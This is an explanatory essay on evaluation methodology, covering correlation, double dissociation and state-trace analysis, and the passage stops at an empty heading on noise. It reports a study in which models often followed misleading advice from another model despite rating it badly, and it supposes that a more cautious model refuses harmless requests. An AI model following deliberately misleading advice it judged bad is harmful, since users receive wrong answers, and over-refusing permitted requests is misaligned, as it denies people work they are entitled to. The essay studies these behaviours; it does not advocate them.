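# What it takes to show that two AI capabilities are distinct

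## What it means to call two AI abilities distinct

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They usually care about the score as evidence of an ability (or capability), which they can't observe directly and must infer from how a model does on tasks. Many papers claim that two abilities are distinct.

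*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models' skill at solving puzzles is "dissociable" from their vigilance, the ability to use good advice and discard bad. Models solved puzzles alone, then with advice from a second model that was sometimes instructed to mislead them. In the February 2026 version, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle alone, but under misleading advice GPT-5 held up best of the five models and Grok 4 Fast worst.

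The claim that two AI abilities are distinct could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four readings

*Separate variation* is a claim about a cohort, the set of models whose scores a study compares. The usual measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line across the cohort. An r of 1 means that a model's position on A determines its position on B, while an r of 0 means that the two have no straight-line relation. Two abilities vary separately in a cohort if the correlation between the abilities themselves, rather than between their noisy scores, is below 1 by a margin the researcher must state. The contrast between GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast is evidence of separate variation.

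*Separate change* concerns a single model. Here A and B are distinct if someone can alter the model, by retraining it or disabling part of it, so that A moves by a stated amount while B stays within a stated margin of where it was. (Two cases with opposite patterns make a double dissociation, which has its own literature and its own critics.)

*Separate mechanisms* means that a model uses different internal computations to succeed at A and at B. This is a matter of degree, because two tasks inside one neural network nearly always share some computation, even if only the part that reads the question.

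*Weak prediction* means that even the best available rule for predicting a model's B from its A leaves a larger error than the purpose at hand allows. A claim of weak prediction must specify how much error is acceptable and which population of models the rule applies to.

An invented table shows how one of these can hold without another. Suppose the scores contain no noise and an engineer with a full view of the networks has established that translation and arithmetic run on separate machinery.

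| Model | Translation | Arithmetic | Spelling | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40 | 30 | 95 | 95 |
| M2 | 50 | 25 | 97 | 95 |
| M3 | 55 | 50 | 96 | 97 |
| M4 | 65 | 45 | 96 | 97 |
| M5 | 70 | 65 | 97 | 96 |
| M6 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 96 |
| M6, retrained on sums alone | 80 | 90 | 95 | 96 |

We assume that translation and arithmetic have separate mechanisms. They can also change separately, since the retraining in the bottom row added 20 points to arithmetic and nothing to translation. Yet their scores correlate at 0.90 across the six original models, because developers with more money and better data improved both. Whether translation predicts arithmetic depends on how precise the prediction must be. The best-fitting straight line misses M2's arithmetic score by 11 points, so it is accurate enough to guess that M6 is better at arithmetic than M1, but not to predict scores reliably within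 five points.

Spelling and grammar show the opposite pattern. Their correlation across the six models is exactly zero, so they clearly vary separately. But every model's grammar score is within one point of 96, so we can predict it that closely without a grammar test.

Two abilities can change separately and still share part of their mechanism. For example, a model might have a single circuit for adding, which gets its input from one component that reads digits and another that reads number words. Retraining the component that reads words would change the model's score on sums written in words but not on sums written in digits, even though both use the same adding circuit.

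Psychologists have argued for decades about whether differences between individuals can be used to infer processes within one. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, held that a hidden variable in a model of individual differences may cause people's scores to differ, but that this causal relation does not hold within a single person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a hidden variable can cause something only by acting within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credited the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

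*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports data from 101 young adults who each did the same nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days. The correlations between tasks across people were a poor match for the correlations across one person's days. The general factor, the single hidden quantity that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores on many tests, was much less prominent within persons than between them. LLMs are not people, and deliberate changes to a system differ from good and bad days, so the size of the mismatch may be different for LLMs. Even so, abilities that go together across LLMs may not change together when one LLM is modified.

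Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, offer a rare case of both kinds of evidence for LLMs. For each of 205 models, they measured the longest list of identical items that the model counts exactly more often than not. Across this cohort, models that could count further also did better on tasks that require executing steps on a grid. In six models with openly available weights, they then found that when a list grew too long, the count stayed readable in the early layers but failed to reach the output. An edit to the model's internal activations that carried the count forward also carried forward the state of a different task, tracking objects. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, which correlations across models could not have provided. However, overlap in six models does not show that counting and tracking are one ability.

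### Levels are a different matter

Models in the table average 60 on translation and 47.5 on arithmetic. This gap is not a sign that the abilities are distinct, because an easier arithmetic test that gave every model 12.5 more points would close it without changing the correlation between the two scores. Spelling and grammar have the same average as each other, but their scores are uncorrelated.

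*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language and semantic memory are among the strongest, and action planning and object permanence are among the weakest. But the profiles have broadly the same shape across systems and differ mainly in overall height. To the extent that this holds, a system's overall level predicts both its language score and its planning score, however far apart the two are. The gap between the scores is a difference in level, and the two abilities would vary separately only if the shape of the profile differed between systems.

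### From scores to abilities

The table assumed scores without noise, but real scores are noisy because models generate text partly at random and because scores depend on which questions are in the test. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* handles this in the standard way. It splits each observed score into a true score and measurement error, then splits the true score into a stable ability and the animal's temporary condition that day. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score, across a cohort, that is not measurement error.

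Noise pulls correlations towards zero. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7 and unrelated errors, correlate at only about 0.7. So a correlation of 0.7 between two benchmarks may mean that they measure two abilities, or that they measure one ability unreliably. Reliability also depends on the cohort, because noise makes up more of the variation among models that barely differ. If each spelling score in the table had an error of about a point, the differences in that column could be entirely noise.

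Scores also depend on the test format. Dai and Fan found that a model's counting capacity shifted severalfold when they changed the symbol to be counted or the mark between symbols. Even so, differences between models explained about three quarters of the variance across 16 models and 11 formats. The scores therefore reflect something stable about each model, though no single format measures it cleanly.

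A correlation from a small cohort of models is a rough estimate, and a confidence interval measures how rough. Fisher's transformation converts the correlation r to z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and applying tanh to both ends gives the interval for the correlation.

Suppose scores on two abilities correlate at r = 0.60 across 12 models. Fisher's z is then 0.693, with a standard error of 1/√(12 − 3) = 0.333, and its 95% interval runs from 0.040 to 1.346. Converted back, the correlation lies between 0.04 and 0.87, so the abilities might be nearly unrelated or nearly the same. The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from roughly normal distributions, and independence is doubtful when several models come from the same developer.

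The opening claim now seems less certain. In the October 2026 version of their study, Robinson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28 between unaided performance and performance under misleading advice, across 18 combinations of six models and three tasks. They interpret this as showing that the two do not go together. But the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.66 (calculated for this report), so a moderately strong relation remains quite possible. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the 18 combinations reuse the same six models.

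### Performance, competence and counting

Larger cohorts and better tests would not settle every dispute, because a score can fail to reflect an ability for reasons other than noise. Cognitive scientists describe this gap as one between performance and competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety.

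This matters for counting abilities because a test usually demands something besides the ability of interest. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. One can ask a model which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Models often do better on the probability check. Someone working from scores alone might list two abilities, one for tracking grammar and one for judging it. That is a permissible way to count, but the gap in scores does not show that the models lack a grasp of grammar.

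Researchers have disagreed about whether a test of analogy also measured counting. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLMs could solve analogy puzzles made of letter strings as well as people could. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they had no general ability to make analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Either the models' ability to make analogies was narrower than it had seemed, or the shuffled test measured both analogy and counting. The obvious way to find out is to let models use such a tool on the same analogies.

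The opposite mistake is to count too many abilities. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that a model may do well on two seemingly different benchmarks by using the same underlying capability. They also describe three ways to define a capability: as reliable success over a specified set of inputs, as a computation inside the network, or as a hidden factor that explains differences between models. The last two correspond closely to separate mechanisms and separate variation. Under the first definition, anyone can add abilities by dividing the inputs into more sets. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists 14 domains with 91 subskills, and describes the domains as "analytically distinguishable but not strictly mutually exclusive". Such a list is useful for organising tests,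 but it doesn't show that models have 91 distinct abilities.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways. Suppose a model is told to answer 57 to every question. It gives the right answer to 23 + 34, but it still answers 57 when the 23 is changed to 24, so it was following the instruction rather than adding.

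Two abilities therefore count as distinct by behaviour only if doing X and doing Y lead to different outputs on at least one input. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot separate abilities that produce identical behaviour under all conditions. Separating those requires looking inside the network. Harding and Sharadin also treat prompts as background conditions, not as part of the model. On that view, a prompt that raises the score on A without affecting B reveals more of A, but doesn't show that the two abilities can change separately.

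Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, holds that an ability gets its meaning only from its relations to other abilities and to tasks. For example, part of what "reasoning" means is that it tends to go with working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests are poor or the concept needs revising, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. That seems sensible, but it means we can never infer a surprising separation between two abilities from the scores alone.

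A low vigilance score is poor evidence that a model cannot tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked models to put a value on an advised action, the models on average gave misleading advice a negative value and helpful advice a positive one, yet they often followed the misleading advice anyway. The score may reflect propensity, meaning how readily a model does what it is able to do, more than ability.

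### What depends on the answer

Whether two abilities need separate tests depends on how well an evaluator who has tested one can predict the other. An evaluator who knew only that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast solved nearly every puzzle could not have predicted which model's performance bad advice would ruin, so vigilance needed its own test. Spelling and grammar in the invented table did not need separate tests, even though their correlation was zero.

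It is harder to tell whether a safety conclusion about one ability applies to another. Suppose evaluators find that a model is poor at A and infer that it is also poor at a dangerous ability B, because A and B have correlated at 0.9 across all models so far. If the correlation exists only because developers have been improving both, it will last only as long as they keep doing so. A single laboratory can break it by training a model on B alone, as happened with arithmetic in the retrained M6. Evidence that A and B share a mechanism would support the inference better, provided the mechanism accounts for most of what B requires. A developer who retrains a model to remove A and wants to claim that B is gone too has to measure B before and after.

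## Double dissociation and the objections to it

Neuropsychologists study how brain damage affects the mind. They call it a single dissociation when an injury lowers a patient's score on task A but affects task B much less or not at all. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, worse affected on B than on A. Many neuropsychologists consider double dissociation their most powerful evidence that two abilities are distinct, and papers that call two AI abilities "dissociable" borrow the word from neuropsychology.

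Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 (Davies, *Double Dissociation*, 2010). Damage to the brain's temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether the deficit was specific to sight. He argued that intact touch in the same patients wouldn't settle it, because sight might be more vulnerable to damage than touch. Better evidence would come from damage elsewhere in the brain that impaired touch and spared sight. Teuber said this combination was needed for "conclusive proof". That was too strong, and by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was pointing out that the conclusion does not follow logically from the evidence.

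Later researchers dropped the requirement that the two injuries be in different places, since they cared more about the components of the mind than about regions of the brain. Patients HM and KF are a classic pair. In the 1960s the leading theory held that information enters long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, he could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF's case, which Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described in 1969, contradicted the theory. After a severe head injury he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material for the long term normally. When Warrington first suggested that such a patient existed, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". The case moved researchers towards theories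 in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that digit tests measure.

### Why a single dissociation is weak

Suppose that tasks A and B both depend on one resource, such as working memory, and that damage reduces it. Invented scores might look like this:

| Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | 98 |
| 50% | 50 | 80 |
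| 30% | 30 | 10 |

A patient with 75% of the resource left has lost 25 points on A and only 2 on B. B is easier, so a mildly damaged system can still do it, but the scores make it look as though the injury hit something that only A needs. Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, and nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for each.

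Robinson and colleagues' contrast between GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast has the same weakness. The two models were far apart only under misleading advice, which is what we would see if GPT-5 had more of some general ability and the other puzzles were too easy to show the difference. A model that was worse than Grok 4 Fast at puzzles but better at resisting bad advice would be much harder to explain by general ability alone.

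Suppose a second patient scores 90 on A and 40 on B. According to the table, a score of 90 on A requires about 90% of the resource, and anyone with that much would score at least 98 on B. So B being easier cannot explain the second patient's scores, and different amounts of one resource cannot explain both patients' scores.

Not every pair of opposite patterns is this informative. The patient in the bottom row also does better on A than on B, by 30 to 10. Next to the patient with 75% of the resource, that looks like a double dissociation, even though both patients' scores come from the same resource. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. The patient with 75% beats the patient with 30% on both tasks, as must happen if losing more of the resource never raises a score. But the patient who scored 90 and 40 beats the one who scored 75 and 98 on A, and loses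 on B. Only this kind of crossover between patients rules out a single resource. (In 1988 Dunn and Kirsner proposed a more general test, the principle of reversed association, which is closely related to state-trace analysis.)

### Criteria for a dissociation

Shallice distinguished three grades of single dissociation. In a classical dissociation, the patient is within the normal range on one task and well below it on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient is below normal on both tasks but far worse on one. In a trend dissociation, the difference between tasks is smaller. A researcher might set the lower limit of the normal range at two standard deviations below the average score of healthy people.

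With any such cutoff, a patient who scores just above it on one task and just below it on the other counts as dissociated, although the two scores hardly differ. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore proposed also requiring that the difference between a patient's two standardised scores be unusual compared with the differences in a control sample. Their *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (2005) reports simulations in which the conventional criteria very often classified patients who were equally impaired on both tasks as dissociated. The stricter criteria kept such errors to an acceptable rate.

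The same test works for AI models if a cohort of ordinary models replaces the healthy people. Suppose 20 control models answer 200 logic puzzles and 200 reading questions, and their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.6. Two more models, P and Q, then take both tests. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals that allow for the limited number of items.

| | Logic puzzles (% correct) | Reading questions (% correct) |
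|---|---|---|
| Control models, mean | 80 | 84 |
| Control models, standard deviation | 6 | 5 |
| Model P | 62 ± 7 | 83 ± 5 |
| Model Q | 71 ± 6 | 73 ± 6 |

The lower limit of the normal range is 68 for logic and 74 for reading. P is below the limit on logic and well above it on reading. Q is above the limit on logic and one point below it on reading. By the conventional criteria, P and Q show classical dissociations in opposite directions, which together make a double dissociation.

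A formal test of each low score doesn't change this. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the usual test, t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n)), where x is the case's score and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of n controls. For P's logic score, t is −2.93 (one-sided p = 0.004), and for Q's reading score it is −2.15 (one-sided p = 0.02), so both deficits are statistically significant.

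Testing the difference between the scores does change the conclusion. It shows that P has a dissociation, while Q is just poor at both tasks. P is 3.0 standard deviations below the controls on logic and 0.2 below on reading, a difference of 2.8. Q is 1.5 below on logic and 2.2 below on reading, a difference of 0.7. When two tests correlate at r, the difference between standardised scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r) across the controls, which here is 0.89. P's difference is about three times that size, and Q's is smaller than it. After Crawford and Garthwaite's correction for the small control sample, the two-sided p-values are 0.009 for P and 0.47 for Q, so about one ordinary model in a hundred would show a difference as large as P's, and nearly half would show one as large as Q's.

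The error bars also count against a double dissociation. Three more correct answers would have put Q back in the normal range for reading. Q beats P by 9 points on logic, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from just below 0 to 18, so even the crossover between the two models is in doubt. More items would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't make Q's profile unusual.

Adding more controls would not help much either. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that a larger control sample gives a better estimate of how widely controls vary, but it doesn't make them vary less, and the case still has to stand out from that variation. This limits power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite found that power was low to moderate, and they doubted that distinguishing classical from strong dissociations was much use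 in practice. In *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*, McIntosh would require only the difference between tasks, and not a deficit on either one, because the deficit is not logically necessary and dropping that requirement raises power.

The difference test often gives false alarms when a case is extreme on both tasks in the same direction. Rittmo and McIntosh cite simulations in which the error rate reached 35% for scores eight standard deviations from the mean. So a new AI model that is far ahead of an older cohort on everything could easily appear to have a dissociation.

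### What the inference assumes

Even if a better pair of models passed all these tests, a researcher would need several assumptions to conclude that the two tasks rely on separate components. AI models satisfy some of these assumptions less well than patients do.

Each task has to depend on little besides the ability it is meant to test, so that a low score reflects that ability. If the logic puzzles were set out as tables, P could be good at logic but score low because of difficulty reading tables. The remedy is to test each ability with several tasks in different formats, and on more than one occasion. This much testing is easy to do with a model, though it would be a heavy burden for a patient.

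The two cases must also share one architecture. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy minds have the same components, so that two patients with different injuries are evidence about a single system. That assumption is questionable for people and plainly false for many pairs of AI models, which may differ in their number of layers, their training data and the methods they have learned. Such differences also weaken the argument against a single resource, which assumes that the resource affects scores in the same way in both cases. A model trained on thousands of similar logic puzzles, for example, needs less general ability to solve the next one. Two altered copies of one model come much closer to meeting the assumption of a shared architecture, which is one reason to study language models by disabling parts of them.

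Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, stated a further assumption, that brain damage can impair or delete components of the system but cannot introduce new ones. Patients who find a way round their impairment are consistent with this if they are using components they already had. An AI model's low score usually has nothing to do with damage. Q may be behind on reading because its developer spent more of the training on other things, and retraining a model can add new methods as well as remove old ones.

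Finally, researchers should not have searched many cases and picked two because they showed the pattern. Thirty benchmarks make 435 pairs, so a researcher with 20 models has 8,700 chances to find a dissociation. If there were no real dissociations, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 435 false ones. Public leaderboards make this search easy. False findings are less of a problem if researchers name the models and tests in advance or repeat the comparison on new items.

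Split profiles are also more common when the tests are weakly correlated. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, counted patients who scored more than one standard deviation above the mean on one test and more than one below it on another. If naming objects and naming actions were unrelated, they would have expected nine or ten such cases among 157 patients. But the two correlated at 0.84, and there were none. For repeating and understanding sentences, which correlated at only 0.35, they found three among 130 patients. A split is therefore more remarkable when the tests are closely correlated. Unreliable tests produce more split profiles by chance, because noise lowers the correlation.

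### Dissociations in networks without modules

Some critics have produced double dissociations in systems without separate components for the two tasks. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, did this with a small neural network that learned to read 40 words aloud. He had in mind the split between abstract and concrete words seen in human patients. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes two such patients. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%.

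Plaut's network mapped a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its sound. Extra "clean-up" units helped it turn an approximate meaning into an exact one. Removing connections near the spelling end mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Yet both kinds of word used both sets of connections. McClelland and Lupyan explain in their *Commentary on Thomas* that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up loop and depended less on the direct path.

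One reply is that the network did have two distinguishable parts. Bullinaria sees no conflict with his own results, only a disagreement about whether to call the two sites of damage "modules". Davies describes the general case, in which every component serves both tasks, but task A relies more on one component and task B on another. Partial damage to each component then gives opposite patterns. So a double dissociation may show only that two tasks depend unequally on different parts of a system, not that each task has its own part. In Plaut's network, even that conclusion could be wrong for a particular pair of cases, because random damage to either pathway sometimes produced either deficit. Plaut's later commentary, *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, notes that researchers used to think of the mind's "functional architecture" as discrete components joined by pathways.

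Bullinaria and Chater found that many such double dissociations depend on the size of the network. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they began with small networks trained on two tasks, and they published a fuller study in 1995. In a small network, a single unit can have a large effect on the output, so random damage may ruin either task by chance. With larger networks, the double dissociations became single ones, and items that followed a rule always survived damage better than exceptions.

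This happens because training the network on one regular word also improves its performance on others that follow the same rule, whereas training it on an exception pushes it toward errors on similar words. By the end of training, the network has a larger margin for error on regular words, so it takes more damage to make the network get them wrong.

These results partly support the inference, since they suggest that a double dissociation rarely arises by accident in a large network that spreads its processing widely. But Bullinaria found an exception. He trained a network on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones, so that frequency counteracted the advantage of regularity. He then obtained a crossover without any modules by removing the right number of hidden units in one case and the right number of connections in the other. This took careful balancing, though he pointed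 out that languages have some of the same balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

LLMs are vastly larger than any of these networks, but size alone does not rule out accidental results. Bullinaria checks whether each unit or connection contributes only a small part of the total input to the unit it feeds. In his simulations, meeting this condition took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needed. Plaut's network was probably too small by this standard, with only ten units in each hidden layer, so some of its individual results may have been accidents. The average difference between its two pathways is more trustworthy because it has a clear cause.

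In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) attributed some double dissociations to chance. They trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3% of its connections. Most versions were moderately impaired, but some kept most of their irregular nouns and lost many regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Anyone who saw just one of each would have reported a double dissociation, although both came from the same network and had lost the same share of connections. Juola and Plunkett suspected that something similar happens in hospitals, where clinicians write up the unusual patients. Plunkett and Bandelow later argued in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* that a network can produce double dissociations without specialised regions.

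The 1998 experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so losing one noun lowered its score by 5% of the baseline (calculated for this report). Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then.

Still, the objection is serious, and comparison with healthy controls does not answer it, because every one of the 1,065 damaged versions might look abnormal next to undamaged networks. A case needs to be unusual among others with the same amount of damage. Bates and colleagues likewise recommend comparing patients with a large group of other patients. Juola and Plunkett suggest damaging the same network repeatedly and reporting the averages, which is impossible with patients but practical with AI models. If damage at one site lowers A more than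 B on average over hundreds of random trials, and damage at another site does the opposite, extreme cases in the tails of a distribution cannot explain the result.

### Circularity and the microprocessor

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argued in *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001) that the whole practice is circular. Researchers look for pure cases, meaning patients who have lost one component of the mind, or module, and nothing else, so they must already believe that such modules exist. If a patient has other problems too, they can dismiss the case as impure and look for a better one. Failed searches therefore never count against the belief in modules, and the list of supposed modules keeps growing.

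Davies replies that neuropsychologists infer modules from double dissociations as the best available explanation, rather than deducing them. He argues that this inference is no more circular than others in science, provided that a rival explanation could turn out to be better. He cites Coltheart as holding the same view. Coltheart lists modularity among his assumptions and doesn't claim that dissociations prove it.

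The case of KF supports this reply because it overturned a theory that Shallice himself had considered settled, but it is not a complete answer. Both theories described memory as a set of components and disagreed only about how these were connected. KF therefore shows that dissociations can decide between two modular theories, but Van Orden and colleagues were asking whether dissociations could ever count against modularity itself. Answering that question requires comparing modular theories with a system without modules. Networks like those of Bullinaria or Juola and Plunkett can serve as that system, since researchers can damage them and see whether they reproduce the pattern.

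Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling the other 385 stopped one or two of the games (calculated for this report). Some of these affected only one game, so by the usual reasoning one transistor could be specific to Donkey Kong and another to Space Invaders.

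Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and none is specialised for Donkey Kong. One game may happen to need a circuit that the others don't. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

The damage did show that the games don't all need the same parts of the chip, but it would be a mistake to name the parts after the games. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more if they could have isolated a single function, for instance by having the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. This again relies on the assumption about pure tasks, and most AI benchmarks are more like video games than single operations. If disabling part of an LLM ruins its answers to legal questions but not medical ones, that part might hold legal knowledge, or it might just keep track of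 numbered clauses. A researcher could check by testing the altered model on numbered recipes.

### What survives

Few people in this dispute now defend double dissociation as proof. Chater concluded that it cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", and that researchers must judge each case on its merits. Davies would agree that there is no special rule of inference, but he thinks the same is true of any other scientific evidence. Double dissociation can shift support between theories, and how far depends on which rival explanations remain.

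For AI models, the claim that best withstands the objections is that two capabilities can vary separately. Suppose one model is clearly better at A and another is clearly better at B, and the result holds up with new items and other test formats. A single general ability that affects scores in the same way in both models cannot explain this, and the conclusion requires no assumptions about how either model works internally. It is often enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a test of A can replace a test of B. The cause may still be ordinary, such as different training data.

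Showing that two abilities can change separately requires comparing each of two altered copies of one model with the original. For each copy, it also requires showing that any loss in the ability meant to be spared was smaller than a stated margin, since failing to find a significant drop is not enough.

Double dissociation is weakest as evidence of separate mechanisms. At best it shows that the tasks depend unequally on different parts of the system. Davies argues that knowing where the damage was can strengthen the case for one theory over another, and researchers who damage an AI model know this exactly. They can also repair the damage and try again elsewhere. But to say what the damaged part does, they need tasks much narrower than the benchmarks that revealed the dissociation.

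## State-trace analysis as a test for one hidden ability or two

Researchers often infer that two abilities are distinct because some change affects one task more than another, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions disappear when the scores are converted to a different scale. State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores.

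### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware, and its accuracy falls on two benchmarks. The figures are invented.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Benchmark B | 50% | 25% | 25 | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 |

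Compression lowers accuracy more on B than on A in percentage points. But it divides the odds of a correct answer by three on both tasks, from 9 to 3 on A and from 1 to 1/3 on B, so the two falls are equal on a log-odds scale.

Neither scale is the true one. Accuracy depends on the hidden ability, but nobody knows the shape of the function that relates them. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday comparison. Over 100 km, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

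Loftus illustrated this with a hypothetical experiment on forgetting, in which recall fell faster in one condition than in the other. He drew four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. The difference in forgetting remained under two curves, disappeared under one and reversed under one.

When there are two tasks and two conditions, only a crossover survives every rescaling that keeps the scores in order. If compression had lowered the score on A and raised it on B, no such rescaling could have made the two effects equal. (Larger designs can contain other patterns that survive.)

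Crossovers are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove. When they showed a removable interaction to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and asked whether it supported a conclusion about memory, only four recognised the problem.

### How to draw a state trace

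Bamber's method tests whether a single hidden quantity, θ, could determine a model's scores on two tasks. Suppose the score on task A is f(θ) and the score on task B is g(θ). The functions f and g can differ and can have any shape, though the usual version of the method assumes that both increase with θ.

An evaluator gives both tasks to every model and plots each model's B score against its A score. If the assumption holds, a model's A score determines its θ, which determines its B score, so B = g(f⁻¹(A)). B increases with A because f and g are both increasing. All the points therefore lie on one rising curve, and no model can score higher than another on A but lower on B.

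Here are invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| S | 35 | 8 | 52 |
| T | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| U | 70 | 60 | 71 |
| V | 85 | 90 | 80 |

Coding and maths rank the models in the same order, so one rising curve passes through all five points. The curve is far from straight. Between R and S, coding improves by 15 points and maths by 3, while between T and U, coding improves by 20 and maths by 40. One ability could explain this if the maths test is too hard to distinguish weak models.

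The coding and translation scores do not fit on one rising curve, because T scores 15 points higher than S on coding but 7 points lower on translation. If the scores are exact, no single quantity that raises both scores can explain the results.

The points can also represent a single model under different conditions, such as different limits on how long it may reason before answering. A violation is then evidence that two abilities change separately within that model, whereas a violation across different models is evidence that the abilities vary separately from one model to another.

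### Why two points may not be enough

With only S and T, a single quantity could still explain the results if it raised coding scores and lowered translation scores, because both models could then lie on one falling curve. Such a quantity is far-fetched for coding and translation but plausible for tests of behaviour. For example, a more cautious model may refuse more dangerous requests and also more harmless ones. If two models differed only in caution, the more cautious one would then do better at refusing dangerous requests and the other would do better at answering harmless ones.

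Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. They proposed looking instead for a *reversed association*, which requires two findings:

- in one pair of cases, the case with the higher score on A also has the higher score on B;
- in another pair, the case with the higher score on A has the lower score on B.

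The first finding rules out a falling curve and the second rules out a rising one. A reversed association needs at least three cases, because two cases make only one pair. S, T and U are enough, because S and T each beat the other on one test, and U beats both on both tests.

In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij worked out when the third case is necessary. If more of the hidden quantity always raises the scores on both tasks, a crossed pair is enough to reject a single process. Most pairs of ability tests plausibly meet that condition.

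Kadlec and van Rooij also corrected Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association appears only when the underlying processes are independent. Suppose the score on B rises with a process p, and the score on A is p + q, where q is a second process equal to −p². As p goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score on B keeps rising, but the score on A goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. This is a reversed association, even though p completely determines q. Something similar could happen if a developer varied only the amount of safety training, and more training improved one part of a model's performance while weakening another.

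### Allowing for noise

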